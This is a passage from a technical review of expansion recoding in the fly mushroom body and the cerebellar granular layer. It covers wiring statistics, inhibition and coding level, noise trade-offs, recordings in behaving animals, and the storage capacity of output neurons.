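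This decorrelation is hard to observe in an animal. It did not show up in the average correlation between pairs of cells, and when the inputs were strongly correlated, it appeared only in samples of more than half the cells. A recording from a few hundred granule cells scattered through the cerebellum could easily miss it.

Other criteria also favour small K. Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014), in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding*, studied when a granular layer can make its activity sparser without losing information about the input. Networks with few inputs per cell, and a threshold that followed the overall level of activity, did this over the widest range of inputs. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) replaced random classes with smooth functions of the input, which are probably closer to what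 motor control requires. The best K was small for all of these functions. But a sparsely wired network performed nearly as well as a fully connected one, which suggests that small K is sufficient for such tasks but not necessary.

### Counting inputs in real flies

The figure of "about seven" inputs per Kenyon cell leaves out a good deal of variation. In *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) traced 1,356 Kenyon cells in electron-microscope images of one fly's brain and found an average of 5.2 claws per cell, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A claw is the ending of a Kenyon-cell dendrite that grips one bouton, a swelling on a projection neuron's axon.

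Cheng, Charng and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila*, compared these data with the hemibrain, a connectome of part of another fly's brain. The γ cells, one class of Kenyon cell, had nearly twice as many claws in the hemibrain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower count to missing data. But Schlegel and colleagues reported a lower K from a later, fuller reconstruction of the same brain that Zheng and colleagues used. According to *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2023), the difference remains when the analysis ignores weak connections, so at least part of it is probably real.

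Each Kenyon cell seems to set its own K. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) describes flies in which the experimenters changed the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells. The number of claws per Kenyon cell hardly changed, and the projection neurons grew more or fewer boutons to match. A stable K keeps the wiring sparse even if development produces too many or too few cells. The result also makes it less likely that the fly with the lower K has that lower K because it has more Kenyon cells, so the difference between the two flies remains unexplained.

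### From 200 cells to a connectome

Wiring can depart from randomness in two ways. In oversampling, some inputs have more connections than others. In grouping, a cell that receives one input is unusually likely to receive certain others. Oversampling can occur even when each cell's inputs are drawn independently, if some inputs are more likely to be drawn. Grouping means the draws depend on each other, and it directly changes which conjunctions the layer can detect.

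Caron and colleagues (2013) provided the main evidence for random wiring in the fly. They labelled one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and traced its claws back to the glomeruli that supplied them, succeeding for about half of the claws. Some glomeruli clearly had more connections than others, but no two cells had the same combination of inputs, and knowing one of a cell's inputs did not help predict the rest.

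Zheng and colleagues had far more data from a single brain, with 7,102 claws, or about 62% of those on its right side. They compared the real wiring with a series of random models, each keeping more of the anatomy than the last. The simplest useful model assigned every claw to a bouton chosen at random from the whole input region. In 10,000 simulated networks, one group of projection-neuron types received about 1,422 claws on average, with a standard deviation of 36. In the fly they received 1,916, about a third more. These types, nearly all of which respond mainly to food odours, also converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than the model predicted.

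A random model that kept the real number of claws on every bouton accounted for much of the structure, but the food-related types still converged more often than it predicted. Zheng and colleagues reproduced most of the structure by assigning each claw at random to one of the five boutons nearest to it, without using any information about odours. This gave the food-related types 1,891 claws on average, and their excess convergence largely disappeared. The axons of these types branch close together, in the regions where two of the three main classes of Kenyon cell, α/β and α′/β′, have their dendrites. So each claw may well connect at random, but within a neighbourhood where food odours are over-represented.

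Caron and colleagues' sample was too small to reveal the food-related group, which also vanished when Zheng and colleagues cut their own data down to that size. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion using 1,745 Kenyon cells from the hemibrain. They needed at least 80 to 100 cells of a single class to tell the real wiring from a shuffled version, and with half of the connections missing, even the complete set of γ cells looked random. Caron and colleagues' experiment had ruled out a strict wiring plan that every fly follows, but not a moderate bias.

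Cheng and colleagues found a second bias, towards the γ cells. They compared the real wiring with shuffled networks in which each neuron kept the same number of connections. Of the 52 glomeruli, 36 connected to γ cells more or less often than in the shuffled networks, and 39 did so for α/β cells. The glomeruli that γ cells preferred were mostly those that α/β cells avoided, and they included some that detect pheromones. Food-related projection neurons reached all three classes. The α/β cells therefore specialise in food, while the γ cells sample almost every kind of input.

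The biases seem to be genetic in origin rather than a result of the fly's experience of odours. Hayashi and colleagues (2022) found that in flies without normal olfactory co-receptors, proteins that odour receptors need to work, each glomerulus still supplied a similar share of the Kenyon cells' input from one fly to the next.

Rudelt and colleagues still describe the input wiring of both circuits as "largely unstructured". That seems fair for an individual Kenyon cell, since nobody could confidently predict its inputs from its class and position. Across the whole layer, though, small biases can substantially change how many cells receive a particular combination of inputs. If the food-related types connect to a third more claws than expected by chance, and cells sample their inputs independently, about 1.8 times as many Kenyon cells as expected will receive any given pair of these types,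 and about 2.4 times as many will receive any given triple.

### Conflicting results in the mouse cerebellum

Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation*, mapped the connections in a block of mouse cerebellum. Granule cells connected to some mossy fibres more often than to others, and their combinations of inputs were more redundant than random wiring would produce. By the formula for dimension, the extra shared inputs should raise the correlations and lower the dimension. In their simulations, however, the layer lost little of its capacity to encode patterns and became more resilient to noise. When several granule cells respond to nearly the same combination, a readout can average over them to reduce noise.

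Han and colleagues found the opposite, that granule cells shared fewer mossy fibre inputs than expected from a random wiring model that respected the cells' positions. This would lower the correlations between cells and favour high dimension over redundancy. They also found groups of granule cells that preferred one molecular type of mossy fibre, either with or without VGluT1, a protein that loads glutamate into vesicles. Yet when they analysed the same connections from the mossy fibre side, each terminal appeared to distribute its output among granule cells at random.

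The two results may be less contradictory than they look. The fly data showed that the closeness of axons and dendrites can by itself produce an excess of shared inputs, so whether sharing is above or below chance depends on what the random model holds fixed. Han and colleagues also had only a small sample of fully traced granule cells. Both teams reject wholly random sampling, but it remains unclear whether cells share more or fewer inputs than chance predicts.

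### What structured wiring makes easier to learn

Uneven sampling reduces the dimension. If half of the fly's 50 channels supplied three quarters of the claws, two Kenyon cells would share about a quarter more inputs on average than under even sampling. In a discrimination task simulated by Zheng and colleagues, a network in which every glomerulus was equally likely to supply each claw made the fewest errors, and performance worsened as the wiring became more realistic. But when the simulated odours activated only the oversampled glomeruli, most of them food-related, the realistic networks' performance recovered. Zheng and colleagues compare the arrangement to the fovea, the part of the retina that samples the centre of the visual field most densely.

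Zavitz and colleagues (2021) compared models of the mushroom body with and without these patterns on several tasks. Oversampling made it easier to identify a single odour that activates the oversampled input. Grouping helped with odours that activate every input in the group. On other tasks, the structured networks did worse.

Dorrell and Latham derived the same trade-off mathematically, using the kernel, the similarity of two inputs after the expansion layer. Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, basic functions of the input from which any other can be built by adding them in the right proportions. Each has an eigenvalue λ, which is large if the function gives similar outputs to inputs that the kernel treats as similar. How well a readout learns an eigenfunction, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

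λ / (λ + κ),

where κ shrinks as the number of training examples grows. An eigenfunction with λ = 3κ is three quarters learned, and one with λ = κ/3 only a quarter. More examples help with both, but the function with the larger eigenvalue always leads.

To keep the math tractable, Dorrell and Latham connected every input to every expansion cell, drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution, and assumed infinitely many cells. If the weights are independent and have equal variance, the kernel depends only on the angle between two input vectors. Smooth functions are then the easiest to learn, and no input has an advantage over another.

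They modelled oversampling by making the weights from one input more variable, so that they are typically larger. This affects the kernel in the same way as stretching the data along that input's axis before measuring similarity. Two odours that differ in that input are then further apart in the expansion layer, and the network needs fewer examples to learn a function that depends on it.

Grouping works by correlating the weights of different inputs. Suppose the weights from inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, so that a cell strongly connected to one is usually strongly connected to the other. The layer then multiplies differences in the sum x1 + x2 by √1.5, or about 1.22, and differences in x1 − x2 by √0.5, or about 0.71. The network learns more quickly how to respond when both inputs are active together, but it needs more examples to tell input 1 from input 2. In terms of conjunctions,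 grouping gives the layer more cells that receive both inputs but fewer that receive only one, and the readout needs the latter to tell the inputs apart.

Dorrell and Latham's analysis assumed an infinite layer in which each cell receives every input, whereas a Kenyon cell has only seven claws. They therefore repeated the analysis numerically with sparse connections and only the most active 10% of cells firing. The broad results held, although grouping no longer favoured exactly the same function. The illustrations for both versions used only three inputs, because eigenfunctions in 50 dimensions are hard to compute and even harder to interpret.

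The number of inputs per cell is a bias of this kind. Earlier kernel studies that Dorrell and Latham cite found that sparse wiring favours functions that depend on only a few inputs at a time. A circuit with a small K is therefore better suited to learning that one pair of odour channels predicts sugar than to learning a rule that involves thirty channels at once. Dimension does not measure this preference, because it is the number of directions in which activity varies, regardless of what they represent.

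It is less clear whether the fly benefits from its particular biases. Experimenters can change the number of Kenyon cells and the density of their connections, and Dorrell and Latham note that such experiments have confirmed several predictions about how well flies tell odours apart. Nobody has yet found a way to change only which inputs are grouped together, and the biases might be a by-product of where axons grow. A random expansion should largely preserve the similarities between odours already present in the receptors, but *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* reports recordings suggesting that the mushroom body consistently reorganises them, arranging odours by their relationships in natural sources. The wiring is an obvious possible cause, though inhibition and plasticity could also contribute.

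## How threshold and inhibition set the sparseness of the code

A cell's wiring determines which inputs can make it fire, while its threshold and the inhibition it receives determine how many of them must be active together. Across the layer, threshold and inhibition also determine the coding level, f, and therefore how much the representations of two input patterns overlap after the expansion.

### What scaled inhibition does

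Each expansion cell adds up its excitatory inputs to give a sum, u. Inhibition subtracts an amount I, which is roughly the same for every cell, and the cell responds with whatever exceeds its threshold, θ:

h = max(0, u − I − θ).

Inhibition therefore works like a higher threshold, and f is the fraction of cells for which u exceeds θ + I. If inhibition I were constant, f would depend heavily on the strength of the input. Suppose that each of 2,000 Kenyon cells has seven equal inputs and fires when at least five are active. An odour that activates 20% of the input channels activates about 9 Kenyon cells, while one that activates half of the channels activates about 450. The readout then has very few active cells from which to learn the weak odour, and strong odours share many of their active cells.

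Inhibition that grows with total activity keeps f steadier. If it raises the number of active inputs a cell needs to six for the strong odour and lowers it to four for the weak one, the two odours activate about 125 and 67 cells, which reduces the difference between them from fiftyfold to about twofold.

Scaled inhibition reduces the correlations that come from shared inputs, and also those between cells that share none. With a fixed threshold, two Kenyon cells with no shared inputs still tend to fire together, because both respond more to strong odours. If the weak and strong odours in this example are equally common, the correlation is 0.12. By the formula for dimension, an average correlation of 0.12 limits the layer to about 69 dimensions, however many cells it has. The adjusted threshold reduces the correlation to about 0.005.

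If inhibition held the number of active cells exactly constant, the variance of the layer's total activity would be zero. That variance is the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix, so the positive and negative entries would have to cancel, and the average correlation between cells would be practically zero. Particular pairs could still be correlated, since two cells that share three inputs tend to fire together whatever the rest of the layer does. Constant inhibition, by contrast, lowers f without steadying it. Simulations by Cayco-Gajic and colleagues also showed that a sparser code does not always have weaker correlations.

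### The feedback loop in the fly

In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) showed that the APL neuron provides inhibition of this kind. They gave Kenyon cells a protein that stops neurons from releasing transmitter at 32 °C but leaves their electrical activity intact. When they warmed the flies, the Kenyon cells' responses to odours grew much larger, while those of the projection neurons did not. The Kenyon cells had therefore been inhibiting themselves through a loop within the mushroom body. Blocking the output of just one of the three main classes of Kenyon cell had little or no effect, which suggests that the loop pools activity from all three classes.

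Blocking the APL neuron had much the same effect as blocking all the Kenyon cells. More Kenyon cells responded to each odour, and the patterns for different odours became more alike. Artificially activating the APL neuron almost silenced the Kenyon cells.

One odour in these experiments, δ-decalactone, evokes only 286 spikes per second in total across 24 types of receptor neuron, compared with about 2,000 for each of the two main ingredients of the other test odours. Blocking the APL neuron made many more Kenyon cells respond to mixtures of those ingredients but left the number responding to δ-decalactone about the same, as expected if inhibition scales with total activity. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier models in which a threshold alone was too fragile, because small changes in input moved the Kenyon cells from silence to indiscriminate firing.

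Using a single amount of inhibition I for every cell is a simplification. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, studied how the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron acts where projection neurons contact the Kenyon cells, so some of the adjustment happens at the input. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that activity in one part of the APL neuron inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones, enough for different compartments to receive different amounts of inhibition.

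### Why a sparser code is noisier

Activating fewer cells reduces the overlap between responses to different odours, but a code can be too sparse. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which each odour activates a single Kenyon cell. The fly could then tell apart at most 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that one cell failed to respond. It also could not treat two similar mixtures as the same kind of food.

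Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, analysed a less extreme version of the problem, in which the inputs come in clusters. Mao and Ryali describe this setup step by step in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*. The centre of each cluster is a random string of bits, and flipping a few of the bits gives a noisy version of the same stimulus. Random weights project these inputs onto a larger layer. This expansion pushes the noisy versions further apart, and the effect grows as the code becomes sparser.

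A sparse code is more sensitive to noise because its threshold is high and few cells exceed it by much. With Gaussian weights and bits of +1 or −1, if noise flips a fraction p of the bits, a cell's summed inputs for the centre and for the noisy version have a correlation r = 1 − 2p. When half the cells are active (f = 50%), the average active cell exceeds its threshold by 0.80 standard deviations of the summed input. At f = 1%, the margin is only 0.34, so a small change in the input is more likely to silence the cell.

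Let c be the fraction of active cells that stay active when the noisy version replaces the centre. At f = 50%, c = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For lower coding levels, c is calculated by numerical integration. The table shows the results for on-off cells, along with the dimension of a layer with N = 50 and M = 2,000.

| Coding level | Dimension | Active cells kept with 5% of bits flipped | Active cells kept with 25% of bits flipped | Active cells shared with an unrelated input |
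|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 340 | 69% | 32% | 10% |
| 5% | 620 | 64% | 24% | 5% |
| 1% | 1,530 | 54% | 13% | 1% |

To see which coding level is best, take a readout that learns a random label, +1 or −1, for each of P clusters. It does so by adding or subtracting the activity pattern of each cluster's centre, less the average activity. When it receives a noisy version of a learned input, the squared ratio of its signal to the interference from the other clusters is approximately

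(dim / P) × [(c − f) / (1 − f)]².

The term in square brackets is 1 if the noisy version activates exactly the same cells as the centre, and 0 if it activates no more of them than an unrelated input would. Lowering f raises the dimension but shrinks this term. The product peaks at a coding level of around 1% when 5% of the bits are flipped, and between 2% and 5% when 25% are flipped. Real cells also vary somewhat in their response to the same input, which should raise the best coding level further.

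Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) described the same conflict in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization-Discrimination Trade-Off*. They studied neurons that combine two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, through random connections. A readout has to respond differently to similar combinations, which is easier with sparse activity, but consistently to noisy versions of one combination, which is easier with dense activity. In the realistic cases they analysed, the best coding level was close to 10%, near the top of the range measured in Kenyon cells.

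Babadi and Sompolinsky also reduced both the noise and the overlap by learning the weights instead of drawing them at random. Their learning rule pairs the centre of each cluster with its own random, sparse set of expansion cells. Mao and Ryali object that the rule requires knowledge of every cluster centre, which is arguably more information than the labels provide. The advantage also shrinks as the number of clusters grows, until the overlap is as large as with random weights.

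### Smooth tasks favour denser codes

A readout that sorts random clusters does not need to produce similar outputs for neighbouring clusters. In movement control, though, bending the elbow by one more degree moves the hand only slightly, so what the cerebellum learns about one arm position should carry over to the next. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, by Marjorie Xie and colleagues, compared the two kinds of task by varying the threshold of a simulated granular layer.

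For random categories, the best coding level stayed below 10%, whatever the number of associations, the amount of noise or the number of input variables. Xie and colleagues then replaced the categories with continuous functions of three variables, which the readout had to learn from 30 examples. Fairly sparse codes still worked best for rapidly varying functions, but much denser codes worked best for smooth ones. The difference was largest when training examples were scarce. With a sparse code, most new inputs overlap little with any of the 30 examples, so the readout has little basis for interpolating between them.

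The kernel explains this more exactly. As in the analysis by Dorrell and Latham, the readout learns an eigenfunction of the kernel faster if its eigenvalue is larger. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions range from low to high frequency, where low-frequency functions change slowly as the input changes. Raising f increases the eigenvalues of low-frequency functions relative to high-frequency ones, so a readout from a dense code learns smooth functions quickly and rapidly varying ones slowly. Dimension alone doesn't capture this difference between tasks, because it rises steadily as f falls whatever the task.

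Xie and colleagues then modelled four tasks that animals perform. In one, the network received the joint angles, angular velocities and torques of a two-joint arm and predicted how far the hand would move in the next 0.2 seconds. The best coding level for this task was much higher than for random categories. A model of odour learning in the fly performed best at coding levels below 10%. A wide range of levels worked well for the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The fourth model covered how electric fish learn to cancel the sensations that their own electric pulses produce. Its performance levelled off at a fairly high coding level, close to the one estimated for real fish.

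This accounts for dense activity in the cerebellum without giving up random expansion. It also makes the theory harder to refute, since both sparse and dense codes can now support it. A sharper test would be to make the code sparser than normal during a smooth movement. Xie and colleagues predict that this would impair learning. In all their own examples of altered coding levels, the code became denser, which impaired discrimination.

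### What happens when experimenters change the code

Lin and colleagues provided the clearest behavioural test, again by blocking the APL neuron. In 694 flies with the same genes, random recombination gave the blocking protein to both APL neurons, one or neither. Each fly chose between two odours, received electric shocks paired with one of them, and chose again five minutes later. The experimenters then dissected every brain to see which neurons carried the protein.

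The similar odours were two mixtures of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked were worse than unblocked flies at learning to tell these mixtures apart, but at 21 °C, when the protein is inactive, they were not (P = 0.0012 for the interaction). Blocking made no significant difference when flies had to tell the 4:1 mixture from δ-decalactone (P = 0.53), so they could still learn and remember an odour. Imaging showed that the block also made the Kenyon-cell responses to the two mixtures more alike, but not those to the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone.

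This result supports the theory's claim that overlap causes the errors, though it can't separate the effect of lost sparseness from other effects of losing APL inhibition. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive proof would require activating chosen sets of Kenyon cells with different amounts of overlap, which wasn't technically possible at the time. The theory fits less well with the finding in *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* (2018) that silencing the APL neuron in fly larvae impaired even a simple association between one odour and sugar. The paper suggests, after the fact, that the larvae still had to distinguish the odour from its background.

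Earlier studies had found that reducing the APL neuron's production of its transmitter, GABA, could improve learning. Lin and colleagues showed that this treatment changed Kenyon-cell activity far less than a full block did, and they suggest that feedback compensates for part of the loss. To see how large this compensation can be, let E be the total activity without inhibition, and suppose inhibition subtracts g times the resulting activity, A. Then A = E − gA, so A = E/(1 + g). With g = 9, inhibition reduces activity to a tenth of E. Halving g raises it only to 0.18E, while removing inhibition raises it to E. A modest increase in activity might strengthen the memory signal without adding much overlap.

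In *Input Density Tunes Kenyon Cell Sensory Responses in the Drosophila Mushroom Body*, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) changed the code by altering the fly's development. When each Kenyon cell received more inputs, responses to different odours overlapped more and the flies were worse at discriminating them, whereas extra Kenyon cells improved discrimination. Dorrell and Latham cite these experiments as direct support for pattern separation. The experiments didn't target the APL neuron, so they make it less likely that Lin and colleagues' result was a side effect of blocking it. But changing the number of inputs alters which conjunctions a cell detects as well as how often it fires, so this isn't a pure test of coding level either.

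The closest equivalent in the mammalian cerebellum is an experiment by Fleming and colleagues (2022), which Xie and colleagues describe. Blocking the Golgi cells' inhibition of granule cells in mice made granule-cell activity denser and impaired eyeblink conditioning. *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer calibrated to experimental data* reproduced one aspect of this in simulation. A classifier trained with inhibition intact became less accurate when the modellers removed the inhibition, and its accuracy fell further for stronger inputs. A readout trained on one set of active cells can't easily use a much larger set, even if it could have learned equally well from the larger set.

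### Granule cells in moving animals

Recordings from large populations of granule cells in awake animals have mostly not shown the sparse activity that researchers expected. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* (2018) reviews studies of mice and larval zebrafish from three laboratories, which found large numbers of granule cells active at once during sensory stimulation and during movements such as licking and pressing a lever. One of these studies, by Knogler and colleagues (2017), found dense activity in zebrafish with no sign of a changing sequence of active cells. *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* (2020) points out that many of the cells in such recordings were also redundant, meaning that they responded in much the same way.

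Later work has qualified the findings from both zebrafish and mice. *Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network* (2024) found patterned granule-cell activity lasting many seconds in larval zebrafish, alongside steady, graded responses to the stimulus. After accounting for activity related to movement, Fleming and colleagues found that granule cells in mice responded sparsely to sensory stimuli. A mouse that licks or runs during a sensory test may therefore appear to have a dense sensory code when much of the activity reflects movement.

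Dense activity can be high-dimensional. Lanore and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebellar Granule Cell Axons Support High-Dimensional Representations*, recorded from hundreds of parallel fibres in mice that were free to move or rest. The population activity was high-dimensional, and behavioural states such as movement and rest occupied separate sets of dimensions. This matches the classical theory's prediction for granule cells, but it doesn't by itself show that the cells increased the dimension, since their input may already have been high-dimensional.

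Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues (2026), in *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry*, simultaneously imaged about 143 output neurons in the premotor cortex and 175 granule cells in each session. The cortical neurons are an earlier stage of the pathway and reach the granule cells indirectly, through a brainstem relay that gives rise to mossy fibres. The mice learned two tasks, pushing a handle with one paw and running through a virtual corridor, both followed by a one-second wait for water.

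Within each task, the granule cells did not expand the cortical activity into many more dimensions. The activity had a dimension of 4.2 in the cortex and 5.0 in the granule cells during reaching, and 4.3 and 3.9 during running. But granule-cell activity differed more between the tasks than cortical activity did. Cortical neurons tended to be active at similar points in both tasks, with an average correlation of 0.58 between a neuron's two activity profiles, compared with 0.23 for granule cells. A decoder trained to distinguish waiting from reward in one task was 90% accurate in the other using cortical activity, but only 68% accurate using granule-cell activity. The animals that learned both tasks best tended to have the most distinct granule-cell activity.

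Garcia-Garcia and colleagues conclude that granule cells separate contexts by rotating whole patterns of activity, while preserving the distances between patterns within each context. In their simulation of smooth prediction tasks, a network with this rotation learned much faster than one with a sparse, high-dimensional expansion, and forgot equally little of the earlier task. But they built the rotation into the network, and nobody yet knows how random wiring would produce it. They suggest that context might change how strongly granule cells respond to different inputs, consistently across the layer.

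These low dimensions conflict less with Lanore and colleagues' results than they appear to. Garcia-Garcia and colleagues averaged activity over many repetitions of one stereotyped action before measuring its dimension, and this averaging removes variation between trials. Lanore and colleagues recorded activity during whatever the mice happened to do. A population's activity can have few dimensions within each action but many across an animal's whole repertoire, as Garcia-Garcia and colleagues argue.

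Testing expansion recoding directly requires comparing granule cells with the mossy fibres that drive them. In a 2026 conference poster, *Cerebellar expansion recoding during a mouse forelimb reaching task*, researchers at University College London described recording mossy fibres and parallel fibres simultaneously while mice reached for water at one location or at any of three. Preliminary results show sparser and less correlated activity in the parallel fibres than in the mossy fibres, as Marr and Albus predicted.

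So far, recordings from behaving animals only partly support expansion recoding. The experimenters could decode the reach target from the mossy fibres as well as from the parallel fibres, so this task gives no evidence that a readout needs the expansion to find it. They are still comparing the dimension of the two populations. If the dimension rises from mossy fibres to parallel fibres, the classical theory will have passed its most direct test in a moving animal. If it doesn't, granule cells may still separate one action from another, as in Garcia-Garcia and colleagues' mice, but testing that would require animals that perform more than one kind of movement.

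## How many associations the output neuron can store

An expansion layer makes patterns easier to tell apart, but the output cell must still produce the right response to every pattern with a single set of weights. Theorists usually study this as a classification task, in which the cell receives P patterns, each labelled +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. The labels could stand for firing and pausing in a Purkinje cell, or for odours that predict sugar and odours that predict a shock in a mushroom body output neuron. Each label is chosen at random with equal probability, so the cell cannot infer one from another and has to memorise them all. The number it can memorise depends heavily on how it sets its weights.

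### One pass of Hebbian learning

The simplest method is a Hebbian rule, which changes each weight by the product of its input and the desired output. Let x1 be the expansion-layer activity for pattern 1, after subtracting each cell's average activity, and let y1 be the pattern's label. After learning P patterns, the weights are

w = y1x1 + y2x2 + … + yPxP.

Now pattern 1 returns with some noise, which changes the expansion activity from x1 to x1′. The readout's response is

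w·x1′ = y1(x1·x1′) + y2(x2·x1′) + … + yP(xP·x1′).

The first term is the signal, and it normally has the correct sign. The other terms are interference between stored patterns.

We can compare the two by dividing every dot product by the average of x·x, the squared length of a typical pattern. The signal then has an average size of 1 − Δ, where Δ is the average squared distance between the clean and noisy activity, divided by the average squared distance between two unrelated patterns. Δ is 0 if noise leaves the expansion layer's activity unchanged, and 1 if the noisy version is no closer to the original than an unrelated pattern.

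Each interference term is now the overlap between two unrelated patterns. These overlaps average zero, but their average square is not zero. For unrelated patterns, the average square of x·x′ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the squared average of x·x is the square of their sum. The ratio is exactly 1/dim, so the dimension measures how little unrelated patterns overlap. Because the labels are random, the variances of the interference terms add up, to about P/dim. The squared signal divided by this variance is the signal-to-noise ratio:

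SNR = dim(1 − Δ)² / P.

A sum of many small random terms is approximately Gaussian. The readout makes an error when the interference outweighs the signal and has the opposite sign, which happens with probability

error = ½ erfc(√(SNR/2)).

The function erfc gives the area in the tails of a Gaussian, so this is the chance that a Gaussian variable falls more than √SNR standard deviations below its mean.

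For a layer with dim = 200 and Δ = 0.2, the SNR is 128/P. The error is about 1% for 25 patterns, 5.5% for 50 and 13% for 100. Capacity has no sharp limit, because each new pattern makes all the others slightly less reliable. The formula does not include the number of cells, M, so extra cells help this readout only if they raise the dimension or make the activity less sensitive to noise.

Keeping the error at 1% requires an SNR of about 5.4, so the readout can store dim(1 − Δ)²/5.4 patterns. For the model fly with 2,000 Kenyon cells and a coding level of 5%, the dimension is 620. When noise flips 5% of the input bits, 64% of the active cells stay active, so 1 − Δ is 0.62 and the limit is about 44 associations. When noise flips 25% of the bits, the limit falls to about 5, and both limits are very small for a cell with 2,000 adjustable synapses.

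### The best possible weights

Much of this shortfall comes from the Hebbian rule, which ignores the overlaps between patterns. An optimised readout takes them into account and chooses weights for which the unwanted contributions cancel. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how far this can go by counting the labellings that some choice of weights can produce. For P patterns and M weights, the count is

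2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, M − 1)],

out of 2^P possible labellings. The result applies to patterns in general position, meaning that any M of them are linearly independent (or all of them, if there are fewer than M).

For example, a neuron with two binary inputs and a constant input has three weights and four possible input patterns. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that the neuron can produce out of 16, and the two it cannot produce are XOR and its opposite.

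Dividing the count by 2^P gives the probability that a random labelling is learnable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than M heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If P is no larger than M, every labelling is learnable. At P = 2M the probability is one half, and for large M it drops steeply around that point, so the capacity of a perceptron is two random patterns per weight. For a readout with 2,000 weights, the probability is 99.9% with 3,800 patterns and 0.1% with 4,200.

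The model fly's limit would then rise from 44 associations to 4,000, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because Cover's count ignores noise. A pattern counts as learned even if its weighted sum is only barely on the correct side of the threshold. Correlations between expansion cells don't change the count as long as the patterns stay in general position. The readout can compensate for these correlations with large weights of opposite sign, but such weights also amplify noise.

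### Positive weights and silent synapses

Parallel fibres only excite Purkinje cells, so none of their weights can be negative. Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights*, calculated how this restriction affects capacity. Their model cell receives input from 150,000 parallel fibres. In each pattern, a random fraction f of these fibres are active, and the cell fires if their weights add up to more than a threshold, θ. To allow for noise, the sum must exceed θ + κ for patterns that should make the cell fire and stay below θ − κ for the rest, where κ is a safety margin.

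The calculation uses a method that the physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced in the late 1980s, which finds the fraction of all possible weight settings that satisfy every association. This fraction shrinks with each new association, and at capacity a single setting remains. With no margin, and with half of the patterns requiring a spike, the equations in the supplement by Brunel and colleagues give a capacity of one pattern per weight, half of Cover's limit. Exactly half of the weights are then zero, so the cell stores two patterns per nonzero weight.

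A silent synapse exists but has zero weight, so it has no effect on the cell. A wider margin makes the stored responses more reliable, but it lowers the capacity and silences more than half of the synapses. The remaining weights follow the tail of a bell curve, with weak synapses more common than strong ones. In a simulation of the learning process, many patterns at first make the cell fire when it shouldn't, and each of these errors weakens the active synapses. After enough errors, a synapse's weight reaches zero and can't fall any further, which leaves the synapse silent.

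This result matched a measurement in slices of rat cerebellum. A Purkinje cell connects to about half of the parallel fibres within its reach, so about half of the granule cells whose fibres pass it should evoke a response. Isope and Barbour (2002) found a response in only about 10% of the pairs of granule and Purkinje cells, so roughly 80% of the synapses seemed to be silent.

Brunel and colleagues fitted their theoretical distribution to these data, which included the strengths of 104 detectable connections, and found good agreement. The fit implied that a Purkinje cell can store about 0.26 associations per synapse, or 40,000 in total, which is about 5 kilobytes of information. A second fit, which did not assume that the cell was full, put it at 97% of its capacity. These estimates depend on the share of synapses that are silent. The second fit would give about 36,000 associations if 90%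 were silent and about 69,000 if 50% were, in which case the cell would be only two-thirds full.

The fit also requires very sparse input. If the cell's threshold is 10 millivolts above its resting level, only 0.44% of granule cells are active in each pattern, or about 660 of the 150,000. Most imaging studies of moving animals have found dense activity, but the difference could be due to the time over which activity is measured. A pattern in the model lasts only about 2 milliseconds, because inhibition cuts off the excitation from the parallel fibres that quickly. If granule cells fired at random, at 2.4 spikes per second on average, about 0.44% of them would be active in any window of 1.8 milliseconds, but nearly 40% would fire at some point within 200 milliseconds. An imaging method that cannot separate events within 200 milliseconds would therefore make the activity look dense.

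A match with one distribution of weights does not prove that Purkinje cells work near their limit, because a learning rule that mostly weakens synapses could also push many of them to zero in a cell that has stored far fewer associations. A better test would be to measure the cell's voltage during a learned movement, with its spikes blocked. Unless the noise is large, the theory predicts brief depolarisations that cluster above and below the threshold, with few close to it.

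The silent 80% of synapses may be needed again for later learning. Brunel and colleagues estimate that removing them would cut the cell's capacity for new associations to about a fifth.

Inhibition might overcome the restriction to positive weights if, as Albus proposed, the parallel-fibre synapses onto basket and stellate cells also learn. Some parallel fibres could then have a negative net effect on the Purkinje cell, which would double its capacity. But the optimal weights would then form a complete bell curve with a positive average, which Brunel and colleagues argue is incompatible with most excitatory synapses being silent.

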